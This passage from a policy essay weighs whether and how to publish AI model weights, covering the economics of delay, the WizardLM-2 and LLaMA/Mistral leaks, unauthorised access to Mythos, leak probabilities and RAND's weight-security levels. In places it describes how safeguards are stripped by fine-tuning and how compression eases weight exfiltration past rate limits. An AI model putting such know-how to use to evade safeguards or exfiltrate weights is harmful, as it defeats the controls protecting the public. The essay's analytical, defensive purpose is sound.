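These effects probably carry over to AI, but the factor of two does not. In a decision about publishing weights, the nearest equivalent of δ is the benefit the world loses each month that people have only hosted access. If hosted access already supplies most of the benefits, this loss is small and the threshold should be high. But a developer cannot observe the value of a release the way a firm observes the price of widgets. The formula also assumes that value changes smoothly, whereas a single discovery could make a useful model dangerous. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives a version of the rule that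 needs no particular number, in which a firm should invest only when the loss from waiting exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

### Where the case for waiting weakens

Waiting is attractive in the worked example partly because hosted access is a good substitute for open release. If hosted access brought only 4 per period instead of 6, holding and learning would be worth 12.8, less than the 14 from immediate release. The two options are equal when hosted access brings 5, half of what a safe open release brings. Hosted access could be a poorer substitute for a model whose main users are hospitals that are not allowed to send patients' records to an outside company, or for a developer that cannot afford to run enough servers.

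Competition adds a private cost of delay. Pindyck notes that a firm may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. A developer in that position might publish early even if it believed waiting would be better for society, because it would lose its customers by waiting but bear only part of the harm from a bad release.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is oil companies that cannot tell whether a site off the California coast holds commercial quantities of oil until they drill exploratory wells. In such cases, the prospect of information strengthens the case for some development. They add that environmental uncertainty is usually different, because biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling the trees. Much uncertainty about AI is like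 the forest example. A developer can test in its own laboratory whether a model helps people write malicious software, although it cannot discover there every use that millions of people will find for the model.

When learning does require acting, the amount of action needed matters. Drilling a few wells is very different from developing the whole coast. Similarly, a developer might learn a good deal by giving the weights to three research groups before deciding whether to give them to everyone, although each recipient is another possible source of a leak.

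Developers can also learn from one another's releases. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, observes that when firms expect to learn from each other's investments, they may all wait for another firm to go first, so none invests. AI developers could in principle be too cautious for the same reason. But the comparison is imperfect because a bad release, unlike a failed factory, can do much of its harm to people other than its owner, including the developers that waited.

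People who expect better information tend to choose options that leave them more flexible. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, but it does not always hold. For an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to publish a particular file, Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that the prospect of learning more never weakens the case for waiting, as long as the information does not depend on acting. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information can lead to a larger first step when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many organisations should receive the weights.

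*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates Epstein's condition. Let J be the best expected second-period result, given the first choice x and the decision-maker's beliefs, and let J′ be the rate at which J changes as x increases. If J′ is a concave function of the beliefs (its graph bends downwards), better information leads to an x that is no larger, and if J′ is convex (its graph bends upwards), better information leads to an x that is no smaller. One of Epstein's examples is a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily do the machines' job, a firm that expects to learn the price buys fewer machines. If they cannot, it buys more, because it will need the machines to profit from a high price.

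Economists disagree about how often such exceptions matter. Epstein's results suggested that they would be common. Narain and colleagues reply that his condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can survive when the condition fails. They also measure flexibility by how much room a first choice leaves for later ones, and the smallest investment does not always leave the most room. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also concludes that the effect holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. For AI policy, the argument for waiting is therefore most secure when the choice is simply whether to publish. A group deciding how large a trial to permit would have to check whether the effect holds in its case.

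### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists have also applied this reasoning to AI directly, though usually to how fast industries should adopt it and not to whether a company should publish weights. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt only when

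αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × L.

The left side is the immediate gain in output. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, λ is the annual rate at which such a disaster would arrive, η is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and L is the resulting loss over all future years. Irreversibility is the only reason to delay in this model. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and society should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

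As years pass without a disaster, the estimated probability of one, μ, falls and more sectors should adopt the new technology, slowly at first and then faster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, an adopting sector has a 50% chance of being unable to go back, and damages are one to five times a sector's output. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

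In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. Another is that when output is growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices little compared with the output still to come. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should spread faster.

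Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The riskiest sectors may even adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation that harms democracy but earns money for social media platforms. The tax that would correct a firm's decision is proportional to both the probability that its adoption is irreversible and the gap between the damage to society and the damage to the firm. This supports reserving joint decisions for acts that are hard to reverse and whose harm falls mainly on others, since the tax would be zero if either condition were missing.

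The forecast of 40 or 60 years deserves much less confidence than the direction of these effects. By the model's formula, twenty years without a disaster reduce the probability of one only from 20% to about 8%, because the passage of time is the only source of information, whereas real developers can run experiments. The model also leaves out aversion to risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about its parameter values. They also use "irreversible" in a way that could apply to hosted models. In their example, schools come to depend on chatbots and cannot give them up even after it becomes clear that they harm learning, although the developer could still switch the chatbots off.

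Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that information arrives with time. He compares "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms before adoption, with learning by doing, in which harms become visible only through use. The more widely people adopt the technology in the model's first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

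Being able to abandon a technology can change whether it is worth adopting. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, that the probability of harm is 35%, and that next period counts for 90% as much as this one. Full adoption then has an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period, but it also reveals whether the AI is harmful. If society can abandon harmful AI, the 65% chance of continuing safely is worth 0.585, which more than covers the loss. If society cannot abandon it, the expected loss grows to 0.76 over the two periods, and it is better not to adopt at all.

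Gans finds that learning by doing favours faster adoption whenever adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes optimists more cautious but can lead moderate pessimists to adopt a little to find out more. When the learning happens in a lab, the prospect of it never speeds up adoption, and it slows optimists down if adoption is irreversible. Gans also points out that caution has drawbacks, citing Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability.

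Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than their conclusions suggest, because much depends on the kind of release. Hosting a model lets a developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. This learning can be quick, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Both analyses therefore support releasing hosted models fairly freely and being slower to publish their weights. Hosted use will not reveal every danger of publishing the weights, because hosted users cannot strip out a model's safeguards and run it unobserved. To learn about those dangers, a developer has to fine-tune its own copy as an attacker would, before releasing the weights.

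## Open-weight release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August and which people have since downloaded more than three million times in a single month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could not have rolled back the copies people had already downloaded.

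### From one file to many

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading them to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. Until someone else downloads the file, deleting it undoes the release completely. After the first download, the developer can no longer stop the model's use, because whoever has the file can run it offline. That person can also upload it elsewhere, and this copy, called a mirror, stays up after the original page is gone.

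Other people soon make the file smaller by storing each weight less precisely. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion weights, took up 807 gigabytes as published, while the company Unsloth offered versions of 94 to 462 gigabytes. OpenAI itself compressed gpt-oss-120b before release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on computers with only 16 gigabytes. Compression can make a model somewhat less accurate, but it lets far more people run it.

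Others fine-tune the weights and post the results under new names. By this stage the developer can only offer a corrected version, which, as Tse and colleagues point out, works only where people choose to adopt it. A hospital probably will adopt it, but a fraudster who benefits from the fault will not.

Developers can't monitor a model once people run it on their own computers. The hosting platform counts downloads, but the developer cannot tell from the count who is running the model or why. Researchers can mark weights to trace a variant to its original later. People can defeat these marks with some effort, and even a mark that survives only helps to assign blame afterwards.

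### WizardLM-2

Microsoft's release of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 went through most of this sequence within days. A Beijing-based team at Microsoft Research Asia built the model, making the largest version by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral had published the week before. The original announcement, which is still on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page, is dated 15 April.

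Microsoft deleted the weights from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* cites a report by The Information, in which an employee said company policy required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the team's apology of 16 April. The researchers said they had "accidentally missed" a part of that process called toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar material. They explained that they had not released a model for months and were unfamiliar with the new procedure, and said they were now completing the test.

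By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Deleting the model also seems to have made it more popular. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had started hosting WizardLM-2 almost immediately, and its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* described a surge of interest from people who presumed that the model was toxic. OctoAI kept it running and had a partner firm, Vijil, test it with 9,900 prompts. WizardLM-2 passed 98.3% of the time, against 89.5% for the Mixtral model it was made from. The model was probably fairly harmless, although OctoAI had a commercial reason to welcome that result and a toxicity test does not measure graver dangers such as help with weapons.

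People can still get copies of WizardLM-2. An archived Hugging Face page from late July 2026 shows 9,808 downloads of one re-upload in the previous month. Another user had compressed the weights to about 80 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* page. In mid-October 2026, two and a half years after the deletion, OpenRouter still listed *WizardLM-2 8x22B* at $0.62 per million tokens (word fragments).

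Microsoft already had a sensible rule and a board to apply it, but the rule failed because a few researchers could upload the weights without the board's approval. A joint decision about weights would also need a practical barrier, such as a second person's authorisation before the file can leave the company, because punishing a mistaken upload does not undo it.

### Whether safeguards survive

Developers place filters around a model to catch dangerous requests and answers, and they also train the model to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters, and further training can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make doing so more expensive. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have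 become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning a model on harmless data made it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may undo some of its safety training without noticing.

Removing safeguards takes skill, but this gives the public little protection, because one capable person can remove them and post the altered model for everyone else to download. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most determined member of the group decides the outcome. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed. A developer should therefore judge a release as if the safeguards had already been removed.

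### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI played the part of an attacker and fine-tuned its own copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, the company trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, contests in which a player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

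They then compared the altered gpt-oss with other models. It performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below what OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" capability in both fields. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would give the public new biological abilities. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues still acknowledged that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology.

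Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

These tests are good evidence of what a skilled attacker could have done with the model in August 2025, since few attackers had better training tools than OpenAI. They are weaker evidence about later years, when people will have better fine-tuning methods and better software to connect to the same weights.

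Such reassurance is also becoming harder to obtain. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. But Anthropic hosts that model, so it can still respond if the worry proves justified.

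### Filtering training data and resisting tampering

A more durable approach is to remove documents containing dangerous knowledge before training. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to add the missing knowledge far better than models patched after training, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% as much computation as the training that followed, though it also removed many harmless documents.

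Filtering has had mixed results, however. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues report that Wallace's team found this ineffective. They suspect that details of implementation matter, but developers publish too little about what they remove to allow a proper comparison. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model can also use a dangerous fact it never learned if a user supplies a document containing it.

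Other researchers try to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them would cost nearly as much as training a new model. Tse and colleagues found that this had not yet worked reliably. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something often hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some evaluations have made defences look more durable than they were. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses attacks during training to prepare a model for later ones. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) warns against treating the removal of information as proof that a model will resist tampering. Another idea is to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of the network and leave those parts out of the published file, but researchers have shown this only in small models.

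### What can still be taken back

Hosting platforms have the most useful remaining power. If Hugging Face removes a model, many casual users will never look for it elsewhere. For a very large model, the companies that run it for customers matter more, because few people own the equipment to run it and these companies can check who their customers are. But a platform has to recognise altered copies under new names and be willing to remove them. Some of the WizardLM-2 copies went up on the two sites from which Microsoft had just deleted the original.

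Licences are weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A licence helps only against people the developer can identify and a court can reach. Many open releases have no such restrictions. The surviving WizardLM-2 page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution, so the people who re-uploaded the model probably had permission.

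Export controls work differently on hosted and published models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. No government order could have switched off gpt-oss worldwide, because its weights were already public.

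American export law also largely exempts published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software that anyone may obtain and pass on is generally outside the controls. The government kept this exemption when it extended controls to the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). A company would therefore have needed a licence to send weights privately to some foreign customers, but not to post them publicly. The exemption makes sense for information that everyone already has, but it also covered the initial public release of weights, which nobody could later undo. The government never enforced the January 2025 rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

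The rule that rescinded it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets computing power instead. It requires licences for exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of remote computing to companies based in certain countries. Its main purpose is to stop those companies from training advanced models, but scarce computing power also limits how widely anyone can run a very large model. This constrains a criminal group that wants to run thousands of copies of a frontier model at once. It does little to limit the use of a model that fits on one processor, and the constraint weakens every year as compression improves and hardware gets cheaper.

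All these measures can reduce how many people use a dangerous model, which may prevent a good deal of harm. They work least well against the few people most determined to misuse it, who are usually the reason for wanting a recall.

### The case for openness

Lawfare describes a July 2026 letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models because Chinese developers had allegedly distilled American ones. Several signatories have commercial interests in open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them, but those interests do not determine whether the arguments for openness are sound.

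Open weights give users control that no hosting company can take away. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June 2026, its customers lost them overnight, whereas a hospital or ministry with its own copy of a model could have kept using it. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and that not all of them can afford to depend on expensive closed ones. It says these users would turn to Chinese models if American developers stopped publishing weights. On this view, the permanence of a release is a benefit because people can build on a model without fearing that its developer will withdraw it.

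Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. Defenders can also adapt an open-weight model to search their own software for flaws.

Supporters and critics also disagree about competition. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. If Ball is right about investment, people who want frontier development to slow might favor open-weight release for that reason.

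The argument from defence is the most contested. Zhang points out that defenders must guard against every exploit while an attacker needs only one to succeed, and that defenders are reluctant to trust unreliable AI tools in critical systems. Early polling of experts suggests that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Much probably depends on timing, because defenders who have had several months with an equally capable hosted model will have fixed many of the flaws that attackers could find with the open one.

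The main disagreement is over how many of these benefits people could get without publication of the weights. Hosted access already provides much of the everyday usefulness, and a developer can give weights to selected researchers, though recipients sometimes leak them. Neither arrangement makes users independent of the developer, so supporters of openness consider both poor substitutes. Their argument is strongest for models of moderate ability, which can bring most of these benefits with little risk of catastrophe. It is therefore a much stronger argument against broad restrictions than against a joint decision on a handful of the most capable models.

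Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that US-made open-weight models are exempt from the government's voluntary review of new frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes the exemption, though it accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea. Its position seems right, because a review before release is more useful for a model that nobody can recall than for one that its developer can switch off.

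### Publishing behind the frontier

Many developers already limit the risk by keeping their best models closed and publishing weaker ones. The NTIA, a US government agency, reported that companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft had released weights, "though not always their most advanced models". Casper and colleagues put the best open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

This delay is useful because, by the time an open model reaches a given level of ability, people have used hosted models of similar ability for months, and the developers of those models have seen how some users try to abuse them.

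But a model that stays behind the frontier can still pass any fixed level of danger. Zhang notes that Anthropic decided in spring 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the general public because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. If the usual gap of 6 to 12 months holds, someone will publish an open model of similar ability between autumn 2026 and spring 2027. That model will be behind the frontier but have abilities that a leading developer thought too dangerous even for general hosted use.

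Comparing each release with existing open models can also miss danger that builds up over many releases. OpenAI used this comparison for gpt-oss, and it is reasonable for a single decision, since a model adds little danger if people can already download an equivalent. But if each new release is 5% more dangerous than the last, the total increase after ten releases is 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

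A framework that the Chinese developer Z.AI helped write sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full if its risk would remain acceptable even after someone maliciously altered it. A yellow model should have staged or restricted access, and a red one should not be published. Because developers cannot add protections after publication, the framework treats open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than hosted ones. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, giving it first to vetted security partners, then offering wider hosted access, and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

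Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when to publish weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

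## Leaks of weights given to selected recipients

A developer that hesitates to publish a model's weights can first give them to a few vetted recipients as a trial. The developer cannot reliably end the trial by asking for the files back, because each recipient holds a complete copy and the developer cannot be sure that anyone has deleted it. If one recipient leaks the weights to the public, the model is openly released without the developer's consent.

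### LLaMA and the Mistral leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers at government agencies, non-governmental organisations and other institutions. Applicants had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and Meta approved them case by case. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people who download a file pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

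Other users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests, but the weights kept circulating. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, reproduces a letter of 6 June in which the two US senators described LLaMA as available to anyone in the world. They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal, and asked how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered giving them access through an API or in a closed test environment instead.

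After the leak, Meta's licence restrained only the people who chose to respect it. Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned a LLaMA model to follow instructions withheld their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, but someone running a spam operation had no reason to wait. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. A developer can give honest users access by publishing the weights officially, but this doesn't take them away from malicious actors. Meta said after the leak that it would continue its open research practices (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*), and it later let anyone download newer Llama models.

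Mistral gave an early model to only a few selected customers, but it still leaked. According to VentureBeat, a user called Miqu Dev posted a compressed model on Hugging Face on about 28 January 2024, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Hugging Face page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and the posted model scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked it.

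The file carried a watermark, which could help trace the leak but could not undo it. Mensch commented under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that there appeared to be no plans to remove the files. By then somebody had posted an uncompressed version.

### How much two leaks can prove

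These two cases show that a leak can follow within days of a transfer, and that one person can cause it without meaning any harm. They cannot be used to estimate how often such transfers lead to leaks, because nobody publishes a list of the times developers gave weights to selected recipients and nothing went wrong.

Both developers also favoured sharing. Meta invited applications from researchers around the world, and Mensch described the leaked model as an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". The LLaMA leak is poor evidence about what would happen if a company lent its best model to three government laboratories, to run in guarded rooms on machines with no internet connection, because that company would be taking far more care.

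No third leak of this kind seems to have been confirmed by the end of November 2026, although there have been claims. That autumn, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, claimed in *numbat* to be uploading an unfinished Anthropic model in 772 files. The evidence was a codename that had appeared in an earlier leak of Anthropic's source code, and the files' consistency with one another. A patient hoaxer could arrange both, so this should not count as a leak unless better evidence appears.

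The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts about the theft of weights, and many of those who worked in national security said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because the leakers wanted other people to have the weights. A government that stole weights for its own use would want to keep them to itself. Public leaks may therefore exaggerate the danger that careless recipients pose to well-guarded weights and provide almost no evidence about the danger from spies.

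### Outsiders who reached Mythos but not its weights

In April 2026 Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos, a model it had judged too dangerous for the general public. The recipients included Apple, Google, Microsoft and about 40 other organisations, which were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the release.

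The intrusion needed little technical skill. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's credentials with details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training work, to locate the model. They reportedly avoided using it for cyberattacks, perhaps to avoid detection.

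Anthropic later gave an account of what appears to be the same episode, though some details differ. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. It found that nobody had taken any weights.

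Meta had no such remedy in 2023, however quickly it reacted. If the contractors had copied the Mythos weights during those two weeks, Anthropic could have cancelled every key without affecting their copy. But even with a hosted model, the 90 minutes began only when somebody told Anthropic, and the intruders kept whatever they had learned from the model by then.

### How the risk grows with each recipient

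If each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking the weights in a given year, and their leaks are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the true one. Sharing with one recipient is then fairly safe. With five recipients, the chance of a leak within the year is about 10%, and with 40 it is about 55%. Keeping the yearly chance below 5% with 40 recipients would require each to leak no more than about once in 780 years on average.

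The formula has the same form as the one for the unilateralist's curse because in both cases one actor can determine the outcome for everyone. The least careful recipient can let the weights leak even if all the others protect them, just as the most optimistic developer can release a model even if all the others hold back.

The 2% figure may be less pessimistic than it sounds, because a "recipient" is usually an organisation. If 50 employees can copy the file, and each has a one in 2,500 chance of leaking it in a year, the organisation has about a 2% chance of a leak that year. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security officer, making the same point about the Mythos release. Anthropic had limited it to about 40 companies, but thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and he thought each additional person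 made a leak more likely.

Recipients' leaks are probably not independent, because recipients use the same cloud providers and software and hire the same contractors. The breach at Mercor helped outsiders find a model belonging to a different company. Shared weaknesses make leaks tend to happen together, so if each recipient's risk stays the same, a year with at least one leak becomes less likely. If either all 40 recipients leak or none do, the chance of a leak is just 2%. A more realistic model might combine a 1% chance of a shared flaw that exposes every copy with a separate 1% chance for each recipient. Each recipient's risk is still about 2%, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 55% with independent leaks to 34%.

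Differences in carefulness work the other way, slightly raising the chance of a leak for the same average risk. Suppose that 39 recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking and one careless recipient has a 41% chance, so that the average is still 2%. The chance of at least one leak is then 60%. Removing the careless recipient cuts it to 32%, whereas keeping that recipient would leave it at 41% even if the other 39 never leaked. Vetting is therefore much more useful if it can identify the weakest recipient than if it only confirms that most recipients are respectable.

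The chance of a leak grows with the time recipients keep the weights, just as it grows with the number of recipients. If all 40 recipients keep their copies for three years, the chance rises to 91%. But an old model does less damage when it leaks, because open models will usually have caught up with it within about a year.

### How many recipients are too many

The two-period example used to value waiting can also show when a trial with outsiders is worth the risk. Each period now lasts a year. Hosting the model and testing it without outsiders was worth 14.1 if the tests had a 50% chance of revealing the truth.

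Now suppose that giving the weights to outside researchers for the first year would settle the question for certain. If the weights leak, however, everyone has them in the second year whatever the researchers have found. A leak therefore costs as much as a rival's release did in that example, and with L as its probability the trial is worth

15.2 − 2.2L.

With three recipients and a 2% leak risk from each, L is about 6% and the trial is worth 15.1, clearly better than testing alone. With 40 recipients, the trial is worth slightly less than 14, and the developer should not share the weights. The two plans are worth about the same at 34 recipients. If an unsafe release would cause a loss of 50 per period instead of 5, the developer should share the weights with no more than seven recipients.

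These limits depend on invented numbers and on the assumption that three research groups can learn as much as 40, which will sometimes be false. The general pattern is more reliable. A fairly wide trial can still be sensible for a model that would do modest harm if it leaked, but a trial of a very dangerous model is sensible only if it is small and short. Sending such a model to dozens of organisations and letting them keep it is better described as a slow open release than as a limited trial.

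### Security of stored weights

These calculations treat the risk from each recipient as fixed, but recipients can reduce it. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery, extortion and military takeover, and found evidence that attackers had already used most of them against real systems of some kind. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

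| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity besides a password |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff computers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
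| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage with no connection to outside networks |

The jump from level 2 to level 3 matters most for gated weights, because level 2 is not designed to stop insiders. An employee of a customer leaked the Mistral model, and the same leak could have happened at a recipient with level 2, or good ordinary, security. A developer that wants protection against insiders has to require level 3 at every recipient. Strong security at its own offices does not prevent this kind of leak and, as RAND points out, thieves can take a less secure copy from somewhere else.

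Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to use them falls to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical. Experts also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data can leave a system. Supporters considered this an extremely useful defence, while critics thought it would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work.

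RAND assumed that the size of frontier models would make theft easier to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that compression weakens that assumption. If a system limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 81 days to extract all 807 gigabytes of Qwen3.5, but less than ten days to extract the smallest compressed version, which is 94 gigabytes.

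In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Leading developers have improved their defences since then. Anthropic adopted stricter protection against weight theft in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In 2026 it cut the number of standing permissions to access systems that hold weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. In October it reported that it had prototyped its main workflows under what it called "extreme security practices".

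On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reported that Amodei denied any incident had prompted the delay. If a company with Anthropic's money and staff still needs time to improve its security, it would be rash to assume that a university department or a small security firm can guard the same weights equally well.

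Many recipients do not need a copy of the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free access to its full weights, so a developer can keep them on its own machines and let outsiders work through an interface that makes them hard to copy. Researchers could fine-tune the model there and examine its internal workings, if the developer built the tools for it. The senators' question to Meta pointed to the same solution. The developer has to do some engineering, and outside researchers get less privacy and less freedom to try unplanned experiments. This arrangement also doesn't help a ministry or hospital that wants to be independent of its supplier.

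## Hosted models: what withdrawal undoes and what it leaves

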